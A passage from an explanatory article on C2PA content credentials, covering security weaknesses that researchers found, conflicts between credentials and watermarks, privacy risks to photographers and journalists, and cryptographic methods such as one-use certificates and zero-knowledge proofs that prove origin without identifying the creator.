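| Weak file integrity | Detect changes to the parts of the file that the hash covers | C2PA |
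| Timestamp agreement | Agree with the signer on the time-stamp | Added by the researchers |
| Validator consistency | Reach the same verdict as other validators that use the same version and trust lists | Added by the researchers |
| Strong file integrity | Detect changes anywhere in the file, including ordinary metadata | Added by the researchers |

They concluded that C2PA achieves none of the five, though its failure on claim integrity is less serious than it sounds. The formal analysis found that signers and validators do agree on the assertions. In the abstract of a February talk, UMBC's *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), the same researchers wrote that C2PA achieves its limited goal of making tampering with assertions evident. The April verdict is harsher because validators may accept a key that its owner knows to be compromised, and whoever holds such a key can sign anything.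 Validators can still detect a changed assertion if the key is safe.

**Time-stamps.** The formal analysis did find a fault here. Someone can replace a time-stamp without detection, because the time-stamp covers the camera's signature but nothing the camera has signed refers back to the time-stamp. Conforming validators may also accept conflicting time-stamps on the same file. The researchers changed the date on a sample image, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's checking site displayed the new date without warning that it might not be the original.

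An honest time-stamping authority stamps only the current time, so a replacement stamp from one could make the flood photograph look newer than it is, but not older. The new stamp would accurately record when it was issued, but most viewers will read it as the date of the picture. If a photograph signed on Monday appears to date from the following month, someone can argue that the photographer made it after the water had gone down. Golaszewski and colleagues propose preventing this by putting evidence of the time into an assertion that the camera signs.

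**Revocation.** C2PA makes online revocation checks optional and forbids the main alternative, a published list of revoked certificates that validators can download in full. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that such lists are better for privacy. They also say that an attacker who can use a compromised key without detection defeats all five goals.

Some developers deliberately leave out online checks. The encypher-c2pa validator never goes online and reads only the revocation statements that signers have placed inside the manifest, so the same file, trust lists and validation time always give the same result. But a statement from the time of signing can't cover later events. If a Z6III had attached one in August 2025, it would have correctly shown that Nikon had not yet revoked the certificate, and the file would still contain that statement today.

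**Disagreeing validators.** The Nikon image was not an isolated case. Golaszewski and colleagues found that one tool could mark an image valid while another marked it invalid, and that users could get conflicting answers about whether AI had generated it. Different trust lists would explain some of these conflicts, so the researchers aim for agreement only among validators with the same lists and version. They blame the conflicts on missing version numbers and permissive rules, such as those that let validators ignore malformed fields.

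**Location.** The Pixel 10 Pro stored GPS coordinates outside the part of the file that the hash covers. The researchers changed the coordinates in one of its pictures, and a conforming validator from ProofMode displayed the false location without detecting the change. C2PA never promised to protect metadata outside the hash, but a reader who sees a map beside a valid credential is unlikely to know that. The location may be the most important fact about some photographs, such as one of a flood.

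**Expiry.** An image from a pilot project run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. US federal law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months. According to C2PA's security guidance, validators can check manifests indefinitely, even after the signer's certificate has expired or been revoked. This works only if the signer obtained a trusted time-stamp and the validator still recognises the authorities involved. Golaszewski and colleagues report that some signed files have become unverifiable within months.

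The researchers found that conformance certification relied largely on companies' reports about their own products, and that nobody examined how the products worked or their source code. The programme set no security requirements for validators, so a validator that never checks for revoked certificates can be a conforming product, and it doesn't violate the specification either.

C2PA does not appear to have published a reply to the study, though its security guidance acknowledges that the specification may contain mistakes and explains how to report them. Golaszewski and colleagues credit version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro with adopting some of their suggestions, but their summary does not list which ones. Version 2.3 manifests can include an optional version number, which partly addresses the complaint that this information was missing. The February abstract describes leaving Exif metadata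 out of the claim as a fault of the "initial" Pixel 10 software, which suggests that Google has since changed it. Online revocation checks remain optional, and signers can still exclude metadata from the hash. The researchers say version 2.4 addressed none of their concerns.

They still call C2PA a promising idea but advise against relying on it yet for financial disclosures, journalism or legal evidence. Of their six recommendations, mandatory revocation checks and independent audits of certified products would have done most to limit the damage in the Nikon case. An audit might have caught the flaw before launch and so prevented Horshack from producing the forged pug image. Revocation checks help only after someone has found and reported a forgery.

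### When a credential and a watermark disagree

A watermark in the pixels can sometimes expose a misleading credential. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) studied files whose watermark and credential contradict each other. They generated 500 images with an AI model and added an invisible watermark identifying them as synthetic. They then produced signed versions, some with a manifest disclosing that AI had made the picture and others with a manifest recording only an edit in a photo program.

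The second version passed both checks. A validator found an intact credential with no mention of AI, while a watermark detector identified the same picture as machine-made. The signature was genuine, but the signer had left out the use of AI. Neither check uses the other's result, and the researchers knew of no working system that compared the two.

They then built a joint check and tested it on 2,000 images covering four combinations of credential and watermark, plus 1,500 contradictory images that they had compressed, cropped or degraded to simulate a screenshot. It classified all 3,500 correctly.

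The contradiction is real, but the paper makes the credential sound more deceptive than it is. Nemecek and colleagues describe the misleading manifest as asserting human authorship, but the example they print records an edit and gives no source type, so it doesn't identify who or what made the picture. A careful app would report the origin as unknown. They also signed the files with a certificate they had issued themselves, because they were studying omissions rather than forged certificates. A validator that used only the official trust list would have classified these manifests as valid at most, not trusted.

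The perfect score came from a test that used only one image generator and one watermark, which the researchers had added themselves. If a model adds no watermark, or someone removes it, a joint check has nothing to compare with the credential.

Detectors can also flag real photographs as AI-made. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, reported in October that Google's watermark detector had flagged five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them said they weren't. Google updated the detector after the investigation. If those pictures had carried camera credentials, a platform that treated every conflict between a credential and the detector as a sign of forgery would have labelled what appear to be genuine photographs as forgeries. Even a detector that wrongly flagged only one real picture in 10,000 would flag 100 of every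 million real pictures it checked.

### Making real pictures look synthetic

Google's detector made those mistakes by accident, but someone could produce the same result deliberately. Young and colleagues call a deception a "reversal" attack when it inverts the signals people rely on, so that synthetic content appears authentic or authentic content appears synthetic. The Nikon and Pixel forgeries made AI images pass as photographs. An attacker could also do the opposite and get an app to present a genuine photograph of the flood as AI-made, which would give anyone embarrassed by the picture an official-looking reason to dismiss it.

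An attacker can mislead viewers with an accurate record if the display oversimplifies it. The edit that removed the bystander from the flood photograph changed a small part of the frame, and the record of it is accurate. If a social media site reduces that record to a badge reading "AI", viewers may conclude that a model generated the whole scene. Young and colleagues therefore want validators to show where the picture was edited, with thumbnails of the earlier versions if possible. They also want platforms to preserve the full manifest so that people can see the details behind the badge.

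Their main technical proposal is to link a securely signed manifest to an invisible watermark that can lead a validator back to it. They argue that, under defined conditions, this would let a validator confirm a file's recorded origin and edits with high confidence. They suggest that public tools consider showing only results of that quality and leave weaker signals to forensic investigators, who know how to interpret them. Microsoft helped to found C2PA and sells AI image tools, so it has an interest in this approach succeeding, but the researchers acknowledge that many genuine pictures will never qualify for a high-confidence result and warn that people may discredit them for lacking one.

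Young and colleagues also favour a standard visible mark wherever regulators require one, but they assume people will attack that too. A campaign of reversals could succeed by eroding public trust, even if it fooled no one about a particular picture. C2PA's security guidance lists this loss of trust as a threat in its own right, because frequent forgeries could make people lose patience with credentials even if the specification was not directly at fault.

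## What can a credential reveal about the person who made the work?

A credential can put the creator in danger even when it is accurate, intact and trusted. The coordinates in the flood photograph help a picture editor confirm which street it shows, but they would be just as useful to the police if the photographer had crossed a cordon to take it. C2PA's core format no longer has a place for a person's name, but a manifest holds several other kinds of information that can be used to identify the creator.

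For a September 2025 study, World Privacy Forum researchers traced this information by reading version 2.1 of the specification and related documents, following public discussions among developers, and interviewing people who design C2PA or build it into products. Their first main finding was that the framework affects privacy, because manifests can hold sensitive data and C2PA limits what anyone may redact. They also found that it can tie files to verified identities, and that software can use its signals, including the absence of a manifest, to judge how far to trust a file. This kind of research shows what the design allows but doesn't measure how many people it has exposed.

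| Information | What it can disclose | Does C2PA require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Signing certificate | The maker or product that signed, and which other files carry the same certificate | Yes |
| Name of the signing device or program | The creator's tools | Yes |
| List of actions | How the file began and which edits followed, including AI edits | Yes, and nobody may redact it |
| Camera and lens details, including any serial number | Which device took the picture, and perhaps who owns it | No |
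| GPS position | Where the photographer stood | No |
| Trusted time-stamp | A time by which the signature existed | No, though old files may fail validation without one |
| Thumbnails of earlier versions | What an editor later cropped or hid | No |
| Identity assertion | A name, an account, an employer or an official document | No |

C2PA decides what a manifest must contain, but the company that makes the camera or program decides which optional items it adds without asking the user. An item marked "No" in the table can therefore still be on by default in a particular product. C2PA concedes in its harms modelling, which the World Privacy Forum quotes, that a product can add sensitive information automatically, or insist on it, and hide this from the user while still complying with the specification.

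Some of the optional items in a manifest disclose more than they seem to. Thumbnails can, like the one that still showed the bystander. A manifest can also include a depth map, which records the distance from the camera to each point in the scene and could help someone work out where the photographer stood, even without GPS. Ingo Boltz, an election specialist who tried C2PA on an observation mission, warned of "persecution through metadata" that identifies a particular smartphone and its owner.

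The edit history is usually a smaller worry. In its own harm assessment, C2PA (2024) considered employers requiring tools that force artists to disclose their techniques, and rated the severity low to moderate.

### How names left the specification and came back

Version 2.0 removed people's names in January 2024, a change its drafters called philosophical. According to the World Privacy Forum, they wanted to separate a file's technical history from its maker's identity. Names had also been controversial because one of C2PA's aims is to avoid exposing creators who are at risk.

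Many users still wanted credentials to include names. The Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG) first met a month later and finished version 1.0 of the identity assertion that September. In March 2025 the group became part of the Decentralized Identity Foundation, which develops digital identity standards. CAWG's work is not fully separate from C2PA. The group's chair works for Adobe, a founder of C2PA, and the identity assertion goes into the same manifest as the camera details and edits, so anyone who receives the file also receives the name.

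A manifest with an identity assertion has two signatures. The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* (2024) explains that the claim's signature comes from the vendor of the camera or program, while the identity assertion lets a person or organisation prove control of a digital identity and state their own role in the work. The identity assertion's signature also covers the file's hard binding, which stops anyone from moving a photographer's name onto someone else's picture. The group worried that an attacker could otherwise attribute illegal content to a victim.

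An organisation such as a newspaper can sign an identity assertion with its own certificate. A photographer without one can use an identity claims aggregator, a service that verifies identities and vouches for them. The Content Authenticity Initiative and the World Privacy Forum describe roughly this sequence:

- The photographer connects a website, social media accounts and perhaps an official identity document, and the aggregator verifies each one.
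- When the photographer exports a picture, the aggregator creates and signs a credential for that file alone, listing the verified names and accounts.
- The editing program adds the credential to the manifest and then signs the claim.

In the Content Authenticity Initiative's example, the aggregator is an Adobe service. Adobe's app for creators also works with LinkedIn's verification system, which relies on identity companies such as CLEAR and Persona. The finished file needs to contain only a name and a link to an account, not a copy of a passport, but an investigator can tell from it which companies to ask for more identifying information. Because the aggregator issues a new credential for every file, it could also keep a list of everything the photographer has signed.

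Andy Parsons of Adobe told the World Privacy Forum that CAWG could probably also accept Apple and Google wallets and Estonia's national digital identity. According to C2PA's harms modelling, if a government issued certificates to every citizen and the law required journalists to sign their work with them, officials could use the signatures to find and prosecute the journalists.

A name in a manifest can also be false. In *Using the CAWG identity assertion*, the Content Authenticity Initiative warns that a valid signature on an aggregator's credential proves only who controls the issuing identifier, and that anyone can create some types of identifier. Its software therefore trusts only issuers on an explicit list. A reader who wants to accuse someone may not check the issuer.

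### Creators who want their names attached

For many creators, the danger is that their work will circulate without their names. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Progress Report from the Creator Assertions WG* lists influencers, freelancers, creative agencies and rights-holders' unions among those the working group serves. It also lists anonymous social media celebrities, who may want to prove that a video came from their usual account without giving a legal name. An identity assertion that contains only the account would let them do this.

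News organisations have similar reasons. Parsons said the most important signal of trust for one international media company's audience was the company's identity. A broadcaster that puts its name on the flood footage stakes its reputation on it, which may mean more to viewers than the camera model.

Names can also help creators get paid. The World Privacy Forum describes a prototype that reads the address of a creator's digital wallet from the manifest and sends royalty-like payments when AI developers train on the work with consent. Another CAWG assertion lets creators allow, forbid or set conditions on four uses of their work, including the training of generative models. Neither is much use if the manifest is lost, which happens when a file passes through Cloudflare, a large content delivery network, and the customer has the setting that preserves credentials turned off.

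These creators want a name that nobody can quietly remove and that anyone can find years later. Those are the properties a dissident has most reason to fear, so no single default can suit both groups. Wrongly leaving a name out does much less harm than wrongly including one, because an illustrator can turn the setting on for the next picture, but a witness can't take back a name that has reached the police.

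### Records outside the file

Many websites strip metadata from pictures, so C2PA encourages signers to keep a second copy of the manifest in an online repository. A soft binding, such as a watermark or fingerprint, lets software find that copy. The World Privacy Forum reports that Adobe keeps manifests in a persistent public cloud service, and that one prototype puts them on a distributed file network where people can search for them.

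Information redacted from a published file can survive in another copy of its manifest. Suppose the editing program stored its manifest in a repository before the newspaper removed the photographer's coordinates. The published file no longer contains them, but a reader could use the picture's fingerprint to find the older manifest, which does. C2PA acknowledges this risk in its harms modelling, and adds in its harm assessment that some repositories may not allow deletion at all. It gives the example of journalists and human rights defenders in Afghanistan who tried to remove their faces and personal details from the internet.

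Repositories can also be used to search for people instead of pictures. C2PA lists as a potential harm "geofenced" searches for everything recorded within a chosen area, such as the streets around a protest. Journalists could use the same searches to find eyewitness footage, and C2PA has identified search by news media as a use for its data.

**Certificate issuers** can always recognise the certificates they have issued, according to Paquin's *Privacy for C2PA signers* (2026). If a company gives each camera its own certificate through a customer account, it may be able to match a picture to a customer. Nikon had contact details for users of its authenticity service, since it emailed them when it revoked their certificates. Anyone can see that two files signed with the same certificate came from the same signer, because both contain the same public key and serial number. Paquin describes this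 linkability as inescapable with ordinary certificates.

News organisations may not want to know which of their photographers took a picture. Paquin imagines a photographer who documents abuses for an agency and wants to disclose the agency's name but not their own. The agency wants to confirm that the picture came from one of its photographers without being able to learn which one, because a court can't force it to disclose what it doesn't know. Ordinary certificates can't do this, but the cryptographic designs in the next section might.

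**Signing services** can also keep logs. A time-stamping authority receives only a hash, but the published file includes both the signature and the time-stamp. Anyone who obtains the authority's log can therefore match an entry to the picture and may learn the IP address the request came from.

**Viewers** can leave traces too. If a validator fetches a manifest from a server or asks a certificate authority whether a certificate has been revoked, the server can record the viewer's internet address, the time and the file. C2PA rates this tracking as highly likely. Golaszewski and colleagues recommend compulsory revocation checks, which would add to these records unless validators could use downloadable lists instead.

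### WITNESS's scenarios

In July 2026 WITNESS published *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, which uses seven fictional scenarios to show how these technical possibilities could affect people. An accompanying research paper explains the technical analysis behind the scenarios. Jacobo Castellanos was the report's lead author, and WITNESS (2026) says about thirty experts reviewed it. The report identifies three routes to harm: misuse of laws and regulations, capture of the system's architecture, and failures in how companies implement it.

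Two accounts of the report, Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026) and Phillips (2026), in *When AI Transparency Tools Might Endanger Human Rights*, describe six of the scenarios between them:

- A government passes a law against disinformation and uses the provenance data it requires to find a reporter who has exposed official wrongdoing.
- A local newsroom works with a foreign outlet to hide its part in an investigation, but a credential reveals it.
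- Credentials identify a man who makes videos anonymously, despite his precautions.
- A human rights organisation removes its name from footage of war crimes, but its software gives it away.
- Someone loses the chance to work as a verifier of online content because the government considers them ideologically unsuitable.
- A filmmaker unknowingly sends her name with an anonymous clip.

The war crimes case is the most technically instructive because the organisation made no obvious mistake. It had removed its name from the dangerous footage, but it published other work under its own name in safer regions, as courts and monitoring bodies expect. Both sets of files listed the same signing tool, and services that index manifests made the match easy to find. Suppose 20,000 people worldwide use that tool, but only six organisations used it in that conflict zone that month. The tool's name then narrows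 the search to six, and the organisation's known presence in the area may be enough to identify it, even if the file contains no personal data.

According to the report, as quoted by Techdirt, a state could also collect an activist photographer's manifests over several months and map the photographer's movements from places and times that seemed harmless individually.

Default software settings can expose the filmmaker's identity without a hostile state or sophisticated analysis. Her foreign distributors require software that supports C2PA. When she installs it, she gives her name, email address and country, as she would for almost any program. By default, the software uses the CAWG identity assertion to attach her account details to every file she exports. She could turn this off, but the setting is in an advanced panel she has never opened, and only someone who knows the specification would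 understand its description.

For most of the year the default does no harm and may even help her, because her distributors can confirm that the work is hers. Then she films a confrontation between managers and workers organising without official recognition. She exports the clip and sends it to a press freedom organisation abroad, believing the submission is anonymous, but the clip's manifest contains her name.

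The press freedom organisation could still protect her by redacting the identity assertion before publication, if it thinks to check for one. CAWG gives the example of a human rights defender who needs such a redaction. But the organisation would already know who she was, as would anyone who had intercepted the original file. If the software had also stored a copy of the manifest online, redacting the file might not be enough.

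The program could have prevented most of this by leaving her name out by default and asking before adding it to each export. She would almost certainly have said no for this clip. The manifest would still have listed her software and certificate, so she might have been traceable in the same way as the human rights organisation, but tracing her that way would have taken far more work than reading a name.

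The scenarios are invented, so they can't show how common such failures are. But they don't depend on unlikely technology, and campaigners aren't the only ones who have raised privacy concerns. *Privacy Vulnerabilities in C2PA Content Provenance Systems*, a 2025 conference paper on newsrooms' use of the standard, also reported substantial privacy vulnerabilities in practice.

### C2PA's answer, tested against the defaults

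C2PA's *Due Diligence Actions* responds to these concerns. It states that use of the specification is voluntary, that C2PA workflows require no sensitive information, and that creators can sign anonymously or under a pseudonym and redact information they later regret including. Separate guidance explains how companies can avoid disclosing information by accident and how to handle repositories.

C2PA has also examined the possible harms more openly than many standards bodies would. In *Embedding Human Rights in Technical Standards*, Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory (2025) describe how WITNESS, which co-chairs C2PA's task force on threats and harms, led an assessment that drew on consultations in Nairobi, Bogotá, São Paulo and Bangkok. It lists 38 potential harms. A few of the ratings bear directly on creators and viewers:

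| Potential harm | Severity | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental disclosure reduces someone's anonymity | High | High |
| People disbelieve genuine media that has no credentials | High | High |
| Laws force journalists to identify themselves | High | Moderate |
| Authorities use manifest repositories to restrict expression | High | Low to moderate |
| Services track who looks up provenance data | Moderate | High |

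The ratings are judgements by a task force that consulted experts, not measurements. WITNESS led both this work and the 2026 report, so the two documents don't independently confirm each other. But C2PA's own published assessment rates accidental loss of anonymity as both severe and likely, so the filmmaker's case is hard to dismiss.

None of C2PA's answers would have helped her. Her software added her name even though the specification didn't require it, and she could have redacted it only if she had known it was there. Installing the program counted as opting in, although she never decided to identify herself in this clip.

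C2PA's user experience guidance addresses her situation. It calls for products to explain what data they collect and to get the creator's clear consent first, so a company that followed it would not have hidden the setting. But Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory point out that companies don't have to follow the guidance and that no formal mechanism enforces its human rights recommendations. They also worry that a company could cite the existence of such documents as evidence that it had dealt with the problem.

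### When optional signing stops being optional

Even a perfect default setting protects only people who are free to keep it. The filmmaker chose her software because her distributors insisted on it. An employer could make the same demand of its photographers, a social media platform could rank signed files higher, and a state could require a credential for publication. C2PA would remain voluntary in each case, but a creator who refused would lose a contract, an audience or the right to publish.

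Photographers can feel pressure to attach credentials even when nobody requires them. As more pictures carry credentials, viewers have more reason to wonder why one doesn't. A photographer who leaves the credential off for safety then seems to have something to hide, and this suspicion does the most harm to the people with the best reasons for not signing. C2PA's assessment describes a two-tier system of trust in which small publishers and citizen journalists lose credibility to organisations that can afford the tools.

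Some creators can't sign their work even if they want to. According to the World Privacy Forum, Sony said in November 2024 that it would offer C2PA functions in certain cameras only to selected media outlets, which would need a separate licence. C2PA's levels of validation partly help creators whose signers aren't on a trust list, but they don't help those whose pictures have no manifest.

For now, general pressure of this kind is probably weak. Castellanos and Santos (2026) note in *Do We Need a Right to Reality?* that most content still has no provenance data, so a platform that rejected unsigned pictures would reject nearly everything. A distributor, newsroom or competition jury deals with far fewer people and can require signed work today. C2PA's assessors seem unsure how serious the problem is, since they list compulsory participation twice in nearly the same words and rate its severity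 once as moderate and once as high.

Rules can require creators to sign their work without requiring them to give their names. For example, a broadcaster could require a credential showing that footage came from a camera, but not who was holding it. Castellanos and Santos want rules to protect information about how people made content without revealing who they are. They also want the rules to place no new burden of proof on those least able to bear it.

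The technology does not ensure that identification stays voluntary. WITNESS, quoted by Techdirt, explains that a government could make journalists register with a national authority before their work could carry verified credentials, and C2PA wouldn't have to change its specification. The system would look the same as one in which a news agency had chosen to name its staff. Techdirt considers identity requirements close to inevitable once provenance marks are compulsory. WITNESS is more cautious in the quoted passages, saying that the more likely danger in the near term may be a well-meaning regulator who mandates credentials without understanding what other information they can carry. Leonard Rosenthol, who chairs C2PA's technical working group, told the World Privacy Forum that anyone who wants to mandate how others use or implement the standard can do so. C2PA can only recommend leaving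 such details out of policy.

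## Can origin be proved without identifying the creator?

It is partly possible to prove origin without identifying the creator. Photographers can already hide their names and locations from readers, and newer cryptography could also hide which certificate signed a picture. How well these methods protect a photographer's identity depends on who is looking.

The public, including the police, sees the published file. The publisher sees the file before publication, often with more information in it, and may also have the sender's email address. The certificate issuer may never receive the picture, but it can recognise any certificate it has issued and may know who requested that certificate.

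An observer may be able to identify the photographer even if the file contains no name. Suppose the photographer posts wedding pictures under their own name and the flood photograph anonymously, and both were signed with the same certificate. Anyone who compares the files can link them and learn from the wedding pictures who took the flood photograph.

### Leaving information out, or removing it later

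The simplest protection is not to record the location, because a location the camera never recorded can't leak from any copy of the file. But if someone later says the flood photograph shows a different town, the credential can't help settle the argument. C2PA's harm assessment recommends that programs show creators a preview of the information they have gathered before signing it.

Redaction lets the photographer postpone that choice. But C2PA (2026) allows a later signer to delete an assertion, not edit it, so a newspaper can't replace exact coordinates with the name of the city. The new claim lists the deleted assertions, so software can apply rules about which removals to accept.

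The deleted assertion's hash also stays in the camera's claim. If the assertion held only a few predictable values, someone could in principle guess them and check the guess against the hash. Since version 1.1, C2PA has supported a defence called salting, in which the signer mixes random data into what it hashes.

The Pixel 10 Pro kept coordinates outside the hash, which makes them easy to remove but also easy to falsify. Golaszewski and colleagues propose handling removals with additional signatures instead, so that the whole file can stay protected.

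None of this hides the certificate from the public or the issuer. Redaction also doesn't protect the photographer from a publisher who already has the full file.

### Letting the newspaper sign

A newspaper can sign a picture in its own name instead of the photographer's. Its staff check the camera's credential in private, and the publishing system then signs the picture with the newspaper's certificate.

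That isn't enough, because programs normally copy earlier manifests into the new file, along with the camera's certificate. C2PA allows a signer to redact the ingredient assertion that points to an earlier manifest. If nothing else in the file refers to that manifest, the signer must remove it. For the flood photograph, the newspaper could redact the link in the editing program's manifest and then remove the camera's manifest.

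The public would then see only the newspaper's name and the names of its tools, and the camera's certificate authority would recognise nothing in the file. But readers could no longer check the camera's signature and would have to trust the newspaper's claim that a camera captured the scene. Paquin describes a newsroom that wants to protect the source of a signed video while keeping the video's original guarantees. This method would protect the source but lose those guarantees, and the newsroom may still know who the source is.

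### Signing under a pseudonym

Creators who want a reputation without a legal name can make their own certificates. Paquin's example is an artist like Banksy who posts authenticated pictures in various places online. The artist generates a key pair, uses the private key to sign a certificate for the public key, and publishes the certificate on a website. Fans whose validators have an address book can add the certificate to it, but validators without the certificate will report an unknown signer.

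With a self-signed certificate, no authority has confirmed that the signer is a press photographer or that a sensor captured the picture. If an artist signs every work with the same key under a pseudonym, anyone can link the works to one another. The pseudonym is meant to allow this, but one identifiable picture would reveal who made the rest.

A stolen key is also hard to withdraw. Under C2PA's rules, validators treat a certificate as not revoked if its issuer offers no way to check, so every fan who had added the artist's certificate would have to hear about the theft and delete the certificate.

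### One certificate for each picture

A camera can prevent the public from linking pictures by using each certificate only once. Lynch and Hanna (2025), in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, describe how Google does this on the Pixel 10:

- The phone generates a new key pair inside its security chip.
- It sends Google's certificate authority hardware-backed evidence that the request comes from a genuine phone, running a certified version of Android and the real camera app.
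- The authority checks the evidence and issues a certificate without asking for a user account.
- The phone signs one picture with the key and never uses that key for another.

The phone also makes its own trusted time-stamps, so it doesn't have to send a request to an outside time-stamping service for each picture. It keeps a clock in a protected area that the user can't change, sets it regularly while online, and can keep using it offline until the phone loses power. Lynch and Hanna describe one-use keys for pictures but don't explain how the phone manages the keys for its time-stamps. If the phone kept reusing time-stamp keys that no other phone had, those keys could make its pictures linkable again.

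Lynch and Hanna write that nobody, including Google, could use the credentials to link a user's pictures. Paquin disagrees about Google, because an issuer can still recognise and trace each certificate it has issued. Unlike Paquin, Lynch and Hanna count Google's policies as part of the protection. Google doesn't require an account and says its certificate authority doesn't log information, such as internet addresses, that could tie a certificate to a user. A photographer can't check this from the file, and Google could change the policy or receive a court order.

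C2PA's current rules allow one-use certificates, but issuing them takes more infrastructure. A person who takes 3,000 pictures a year needs 3,000 certificates.

### Showing part of a credential

An ordinary certificate has to be included in full with every picture the holder signs. BBS signatures, named after the cryptographers Boneh, Boyen and Shacham, let the holder prove that they have a certificate while revealing only some of the information in it.

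Suppose a news agency issues the flood photographer a credential containing a name, a staff number and the words "agency photographer", and signs all three together. When the photographer signs a picture, their software creates a new proof that the agency signed a credential containing "agency photographer", without revealing the name or staff number. The software ties this proof to the picture's hash. A reader's validator checks the proof with the agency's public key.

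The photographer never shows the agency's original signature, and random numbers make each proof look different. As a result, the public can't link two of the photographer's pictures, and the agency can't tell which member made either of them, even though it issues the signature and publishes the pictures. That protection fails if the photographer sends the file from a staff email account.

The details a photographer chooses to reveal can still help identify them. An agency might have 400 photographers, but if the credential also reveals a regional office with two staff, the proof narrows the search to two people.

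C2PA doesn't accept BBS signatures on claims. A photographer could put a BBS proof in an identity assertion, but the camera or program would still have to sign the claim with an ordinary certificate, which would make the file linkable again. Paquin has built a prototype that ties a BBS proof to a file's hash, using a demonstration issuer and a toy credential. The IETF, an internet standards body, is still standardising BBS.

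### Hiding an ordinary certificate

The last method requires no changes to today's cameras and uses a zero-knowledge proof to hide the certificate afterwards. Such a proof lets someone show that a fact about secret information is true without revealing the information. For instance, a customer could prove that they are over 18 without giving their date of birth.

Many of these systems turn the fact into a long calculation and encode its steps in a polynomial, f, that is zero everywhere only if every step is correct. The checker tests the polynomial at a random point, α. If a step is wrong, the chance that the test misses it is limited by

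Pr[f(α) = 0] ≤ d / |F|

where d is the polynomial's degree and |F| is the number of values that α could take. With a degree of 100 million and 2^256 possible values, that chance is less than one in 10^69. The prover's software derives the random point from a hash, so the prover can't pick a convenient one, and extra random values keep the test from revealing the secret.

In Paquin's design, the camera first signs the flood photograph normally. Software then replaces the identifying parts of the signature and certificate with a proof that nobody has modified the picture, that a trusted authority issued the certificate, and that the certificate was valid when the software made the proof. The proof can name the authority or show only that it belongs to a trusted group. Readers don't see the certificate's serial number, public key or dates.

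This could protect a whistleblower whose phone signs recordings with a certificate from their employer. The employer could identify the employee by looking up the certificate behind an ordinary signature, but the proof would let it confirm at most that the recording came from someone who holds one of its certificates.

Whoever runs the software that makes the proof sees everything, including the certificate, so a whistleblower who wants to keep the certificate from a newspaper has to make the proof before sending the recording.

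Paquin, a member of C2PA's technical working group, wrote in June 2025 that zero-knowledge proofs could allow "certified anonymity". A prototype now exists, but current validators can't read its output because the anonymised manifest uses a non-standard signature type and a custom assertion. Photographers could use the cameras they already have, but readers would need new software.

Paquin compares the certificate-based methods by what verifiers and issuers can link. Publishers need a separate column because the file they receive often differs from the one they publish.

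| Method | The public | The publisher | The certificate issuer | Allowed by C2PA now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving data out | Can link files with the same certificate | Can link them too | Can recognise the certificate | Yes |
| Redacting assertions | Can link files with the same certificate | May have seen the deleted data | Can recognise the certificate | Yes |
| Newspaper signs, camera's manifest removed | Sees the newspaper's name | Sees the camera's certificate and may know the photographer | Camera's issuer has nothing to recognise | Yes |
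| Self-signed pseudonym | Can link all the works | Can link all the works | There is no outside issuer | Yes, but not trusted by default |
| One-use certificates | Can't link by certificate | Can't link by certificate | Can recognise each certificate | Yes |
| BBS signatures | Sees only the chosen entries | Sees only the chosen entries | Can't tell which member signed | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof over a certificate | Can't link by certificate | Can't link, if the photographer makes the proof | Can't recognise the certificate | The first signature only |

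The table covers only what certificates and signatures reveal. None of these methods hides the photographer's reflection in a shop window or the internet address used to upload the file.

### Proving roughly where the camera was

Zero-knowledge proofs can also let a newspaper publish a photo's approximate location, whereas ordinary redaction forces it to publish the exact location or none. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Awan and Collomosse, 2026) replaces the deleted location with a proof that it lies within a chosen distance of a public landmark. A newspaper could prove that the photographer took the flood picture within 50 kilometres of the city hall without revealing the street.

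Computers normally find the distance between two points on the globe with the haversine formula, whose central step is

a = sin²(Δφ/2) + cos φ₁ cos φ₂ sin²(Δλ/2)

where φ₁ and φ₂ are the two latitudes, and Δφ and Δλ are the differences in latitude and longitude. Awan and Collomosse skip the rest of the formula and prove only that a is no greater than sin²(R/2E), where R is the chosen distance and E is the Earth's radius. For 50 kilometres, the limit is about 0.0000154. Sines and cosines are expensive inside a proof, so they approximate them with short polynomials. For 99% of sampled pairs of points, the resulting error was at most 36 metres at the scale of a city and 7.6 kilometres at the scale of a continent.

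Making a proof took 0.64 seconds on a laptop and checking one took 0.22 seconds. Each proof was 768 bytes, far smaller than a photograph. C2PA has no standard assertion for such proofs, so the prototype stores them in a custom one.

The speed is impressive, but the paper's definition of soft redaction leaves a gap that a working system would have to close. The prover must commit to a hidden location and show that it is close enough to the landmark, but the definition doesn't itself require that location to match the hash in the camera's claim. Without that check, a dishonest editor could commit to a different place. Publishers would also need to choose landmarks carefully, because two proofs with different centres narrow the location to the area where the circles overlap.

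### Proving that an edit was permitted

Once a photo has been cropped, C2PA requires readers to trust the editing program. In *VerITAS*, Datta, Chen and Boneh object that readers must also trust that the program's signing key is safe, and open-source editors usually have no way to protect one. They propose instead that a newspaper prove that it started with a picture signed by a camera and made only the edit it names.

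Let x be the published picture, f the edit and k the camera's public key, all of which the reader can see. The newspaper proves that it has an original picture w and a signature s that satisfy two conditions:

- applying f to w gives x;
- s is a valid signature on w under k.

The reader never sees w or s. If the newspaper crops a bystander out of the flood photograph, readers can confirm that the rest came from the signed original, but they can't recover the bystander. The Associated Press publishes a list of acceptable edits that a newspaper could use to decide which ones to prove. Painting over the bystander with a generative tool would not qualify. But cropping can also mislead, and the proof doesn't show whether the newspaper cropped out something that changes the picture's meaning.

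Researchers have worked on such proofs since at least 2016, but picture size was a limitation. Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues' *ZK-IMG* (2022) could keep both the original and the edited picture secret, so someone could prove, before publishing a picture, that it existed. According to Datta and colleagues, its largest test picture had 0.9 megapixels, while cameras that sign their pictures produce about 33. Della Monica, Visconti and colleagues (2024) also kept the original confidential. They divided pictures into tiles to save memory, but tested nothing above 0.9 megapixels, and checking a proof would have taken readers about three minutes.

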